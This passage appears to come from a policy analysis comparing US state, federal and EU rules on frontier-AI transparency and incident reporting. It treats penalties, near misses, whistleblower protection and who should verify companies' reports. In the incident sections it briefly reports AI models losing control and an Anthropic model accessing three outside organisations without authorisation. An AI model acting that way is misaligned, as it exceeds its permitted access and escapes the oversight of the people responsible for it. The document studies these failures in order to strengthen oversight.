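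The state laws fix the topics that a framework must cover but let each company define the danger levels it will act on. Illinois also requires the summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims". New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, and a state office can write more specific rules on this. H.R. 8094 would go much further. The FTC would decide what companies disclose, including how their models perform on questions about medicine, weapons and elections, and would publish the information in machine-readable form on one website.

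A legislature that leaves definitions to an agency takes the risk that the agency will be slow or will loosen them later. OMB has done both, with its late open data guidance and its narrower definition of high-risk AI. Agencies kept filing open data inventories throughout the delay because an older OMB policy remained in force. This suggests that a statute could partly solve the problem by including a default format that applies until an agency replaces it. H.R. 8094 has no such default. It also exempts any "fully open-source" model without defining the term, which would give companies an obvious exemption to seek.

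### An office that knows who must report

Missing reports were hard to count because it was unclear which agencies had to report spending data and which clinical trials the reporting law covered. The evidence for having a responsible office comes mostly from problems that arose without one, and the record has no example of a law that improved after getting one.

New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to run the RAISE Act. A large developer may not build, release or operate a frontier model in the state unless it files a statement of its names, addresses, main owners and contacts and renews it every two years. Illinois copied this requirement but made renewal yearly. Both states will divide the cost of running their laws among the developers. Because the payments are mandatory, the companies have little leverage over the office, and it depends less on annual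 appropriations than OMB or the FDA does.

Failing to file costs $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is about three minutes of Anthropic's revenue. The public list may have more effect. But both states will publish only the names of companies that have filed, so readers will notice a missing company only if they already suspect that the law covers it. It is easy to guess that the law covers OpenAI or Google, but much harder to tell whether it covers a company near the computing threshold.

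Companies may also try to stay below the threshold. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's CSET, notes that many bank customers split large payments to avoid the reports that banks must file on transactions above $10,000. AI developers could similarly find creative ways to count the computing they use. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) summarised advice to California's governor that rules based on a developer's own characteristics, such as its number of employees, could miss important companies. All three states nevertheless reserve their heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which could exclude a well-funded laboratory that sells little.

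The EU requires companies to notify the European Commission earlier, when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so the Commission can expect a report before the model is public. Clinical trial registration likewise lets the FDA know in advance to expect a report.

### Penalties that regulators use

The maximum fine had very little relation to how well the older disclosure laws worked, and the FDA has never imposed its maximum fine. None of those laws had fines that were both frequent and proportional to the reporter's size, so the case for combining the two rests partly on calculations about incentives.

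The New York legislature first wanted penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The final limits are $1 million and $3 million. At its third-quarter revenue, Anthropic takes in $3 million in about 23 minutes and would take in $30 million in about four hours. Neither set of limits rises with revenue, but the EU's maximum fine does. The Commission can also make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which could cost much more than any fine in the state laws.

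Heavy penalties can damage the cooperation a regulator needs to understand a new technology. The Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice. Starting with dialogue is reasonable if a consequence reliably follows when it fails, such as NIH's automatic block on grantees with missing trial results.

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argued that the office's choices in these first months would shape whether companies treated the EU's code of practice as a serious compliance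 framework or a voluntary gesture. The office does not appear to have fined anyone yet, and in late November campaigners were still urging European leaders to back full enforcement (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### A reader who must act

GAO's surveys of managers and the history of mortgage reporting both suggest, but do not prove, that reports stay in use when somebody acts on them. Nobody acted on the contract-quality reports that agencies sent to OMB, and most large agencies filed them late.

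The AI laws are much clearer about who receives reports than about what the recipient must do with them. All three states require officials to review developers' incident reports, but not to investigate them or reply. The summaries of risks from internal use are even less certain to be read. New York and Illinois require officials to restrict access to these summaries, but not to review them. If a company's quarterly summaries were thin, no one would have a duty to object.

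Illinois does better than New York in one respect. Its incident reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, who can sue, and both must review them. New York's new office only has to consider passing a report to the attorney general. Connecticut's recent AI law requires large developers to give their own officers and directors a quarterly summary of employees' anonymised reports about catastrophic risk, as Pao and colleagues explain. Directors who have received a written warning will find it harder to claim later that they did not know about the risk.

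A federal law could also stop the reports from reaching the states. California may let developers follow a federal incident rule instead of its own, even if the state then receives nothing. New York allows the same choice but requires the company to send it copies. Illinois will accept a federal rule only if it also requires outside audits. H.R. 8094 requires neither audits nor incident reports, so in its present form it could not replace these states' systems. It also has no clause overriding state laws, although Congress could add one.

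Organisations are more likely to manipulate reports that influence decisions, as the job training centres did. But ignoring the reports would not make organisations report honestly, and an auditor can check the few reports that have real consequences.

### Near misses

The evidence for including near misses comes mainly from California's first year, when officials judged the Hugging Face attack to be below the reporting threshold and learned of OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control only by investigating. The federal disclosure laws are not a good test of including near misses. Aviation is a better one, because pilots have long filed confidential reports of near misses in return for some protection from penalties.

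New York and Illinois copied California's four categories nearly word for word, so the July attack would probably have gone unreported there too. But they improved the deadline. California's 15 days run from discovery, a date the company itself records. Illinois's 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. New York's deadline runs from that point "or" from when the developer itself determines that an incident has happened, and a company could argue that the later date counts.

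The EU's position is less settled. The AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by its harm, such as death, serious property damage or a violation of fundamental rights. Its code of practice also covers serious cybersecurity breaches and sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the type of incident. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the act, though the attack led to no mandatory report in California.

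According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research institute LawAI, OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving the software distribution service RubyGems, and has not revealed whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI attributes this at least partly to uncertainty about which incidents companies must report. It recommends interpreting the reporting duty in light of its purpose and giving companies more reason to report voluntarily.

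The AI Office has used its other powers to fill the gap. According to a Euronews account relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures insufficient and asked for more information about the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the episode as the first test of the rules, and Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about how far the act reaches.

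A wider definition would bring in many more reports, and California's advisers had warned in 2025 that officials might struggle both to define incidents and to staff the review. The numbers look manageable. If a dozen developers each had 80 losses of control a year, the total would be:

*12 × 80 = 960 reports, or about four per working day*

OpenAI's figure may not be typical, and a broad definition could produce several times as many. According to Ziosi and colleagues, how incident information is sorted is one of the choices that will shape California's system for years. One workable method would be to require a short notice for each near miss, giving the date, the model and the control that failed, and a full report only if the model reached an outside system or hurt someone. This would still miss some failures, such as those of government testers, which company reporting laws do not cover.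 LawAI (2026) mentions that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, disclosed a serious containment failure of its own during the summer.

### Scheduled revision

Each time the Labor Department rewrote its timing rules for job training, centre staff had less room to manipulate their results. But the department acted when it noticed gaming, and Congress usually strengthened securities reporting after a scandal. These cases are therefore better evidence for revising rules than for revising them on a timetable. A timetable might still be useful for AI, because a fixed computing threshold could be out of date long before a scandal prompts a revision.

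H.R. 8094 would have the FTC reassess its rules every year and let it change the thresholds for users, downloads and computing without going back to Congress. New York's office can also make rules, including ones that require additional information after an incident. From 2028 it must publish a yearly report that recommends changes to the law. Illinois will start similar reports in 2029, but its officials have no comparable power to make the changes. California schedules no review of its incident definition.

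Revision can weaken a law as well as strengthen it, as happened with the short-lived cut to toxic release reporting in 2006. The European Commission says the EU recently postponed its main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Wilson Sonsini notes that the delay did not affect the Commission's new powers over the most advanced models.

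Changing the rules also makes it harder to see whether reporting has worsened, as happened when inspectors general began counting fields instead of records. An office that changes a format could avoid this by scoring one year's reports under both the old and new rules. It should also keep the old reports online.

### Protection for employees who speak up

Two whistleblowers, one of them a retired doctor, turned the Phoenix waiting lists into a national scandal. This single case is weak evidence for legal protection, because the retired doctor had no job to lose. The stronger argument for protecting whistleblowers is that the most secret AI reports have hardly any other check.

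Illinois protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the state, federal authorities or a manager, provided they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or created a serious danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the disclosures with directors every quarter. These protections cover few employees, and would exclude an engineer who works on something else and happens to find a falsified log. LegiScan's summary suggests that other Illinois workers have some protection, because the bill also amended the state's general whistleblower law to protect good-faith reports of violations.

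Neither New York's act nor H.R. 8094 has a section on employees. This is a serious omission in H.R. 8094, which depends on companies describing their own training data. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes an EU tool that lets people who work with AI providers report violations in confidence. Companies worry that such channels could expose trade secrets, but Illinois protects disclosures to officials and managers, who have their own duties of confidentiality. A company that retaliates may drive an employee to a journalist.

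### The case against more detail

Every feature above adds work for someone. A developer that operates in all three states could have to send each one a quarterly summary of internal risks, or 12 a year in total, as well as make separate filings, meet different incident deadlines and undergo the Illinois audit. This is a small burden for a company earning billions, and the states could reduce it by accepting one another's forms. The more serious worry is that a small state office may spend all its time checking that documents have arrived and have none left to read them.

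Detailed reporting also creates legal risk. Pao and colleagues describe the case of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary whose driverless car hit a pedestrian in 2023 and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise suggested publicly that the car had stopped on impact, while federal and state rules required it to describe what had happened. When investors sued, the court compared the two accounts and allowed key claims to proceed. The court also treated the company's use of "Level 4 autonomy", a term with a technical definition, as a statement that could be false, but did not treat the looser phrase "fully driverless" that way.

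That mandatory report helped investors and regulators by contradicting a misleading public story. But company lawyers will notice that the precise term caused the trouble, which gives them a reason to be vague. The dispute over OpenAI's risk tiers gives AI developers the same incentive. A government-set minimum level of detail weakens this incentive because a company can no longer protect itself by being vague.

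Standard formats could also lock in tests from a science that is still immature. If a regulator required every developer to publish its score on a particular safety test, companies would have a reason to train for that test, and better tests might get less attention. Ziosi and colleagues call the underlying problem an evidence dilemma, because acting too soon can entrench ineffective policies and waiting can leave the public exposed. A regulator could standardise the questions without prescribing the tests. It might ask which version of the model the company tested, when, how many attempts it allowed, who ran the test and what the result was. Those facts will probably still be useful when today's tests are obsolete.

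A full account of how a model failed a biological weapons test could help someone build a weapon, and a description of training methods could help a rival. The state laws let companies redact for security or trade secrets if they explain the redaction and keep the original for five years. H.R. 8094 allows redactions for security but does not list trade secrets as a reason. Donald Beyer, its lead sponsor, told Bloomberg Government that companies should not have to give away their "secret sauce" (*AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*, 2026). Redaction works best if someone independent can read the redacted text. In Illinois that person is the auditor, because the company can redact the audit report that the state sees.

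Companies may also argue that a reporting law violates the First Amendment by forcing them to speak. In xAI's case against California's training-data law, a judge refused in March to suspend the law, reasoning that consumers could use the information to assess a model's quality and reliability, but that ruling did not settle the case. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with the social media company X against another California law, which made platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. Another reason to ask for facts, such as test results and incident dates, is that companies will probably find a duty to state them harder to challenge than a duty to give opinions on contested subjects.

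Critics of H.R. 8094 raised two further objections with Bloomberg Government. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, thought companies might distrust rules from an agency accused of politicisation. Joshua Levine, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, saw the bill mainly as a new way to sue AI companies. The first objection applies to almost any regulator and is a reason to put the main requirements in the statute. The second is harder to answer, because reports that people rely on will eventually appear in court.

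### Who should do the checking

Experts draw different conclusions from these costs about how much government should do. Ziosi and colleagues want California to keep and improve its present design, in which companies write their own rules and public bodies verify the results. The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which called it "trust but verify". The Carnegie group knows the subject well and has ties to most sides of it. One of its writers now works at the state office that receives incident reports, another works at Anthropic, and one of its advisers has moved to OpenAI.

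Steven Koonin is more sceptical. In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), a working paper from Stanford's Hoover Institution, he argues that regulating how people use AI is broadly feasible, but that structural constraints weaken the usual tools for regulating the development of more capable systems. His argument is strongest against attempts to stop or slow development, since work can continue in other countries, and weaker against reporting requirements, which don't restrict what a company can train.

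*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers who choose to take part. Certified developers would gain protection from some lawsuits when customers misuse their models. That protection could be worth much more to a company than avoiding a $1 million fine, so the proposal might produce fuller reports than the state laws do. But private certifiers would compete for customers, and a developer with something to hide could stay out. The proposal would also remove some of the lawsuits that now give outsiders a reason to read the reports.

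Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accepts that private firms could gradually take over the checking if the government approves them and can always step in when they fail. It also opposes overriding any state law on frontier AI unless the federal replacement meets minimum conditions. It is safer for a new reporting system to start with public checking and move to private checking later, because a public check can be hard to restore once the law no longer requires it, as the inspectors general's lapsed reviews show.
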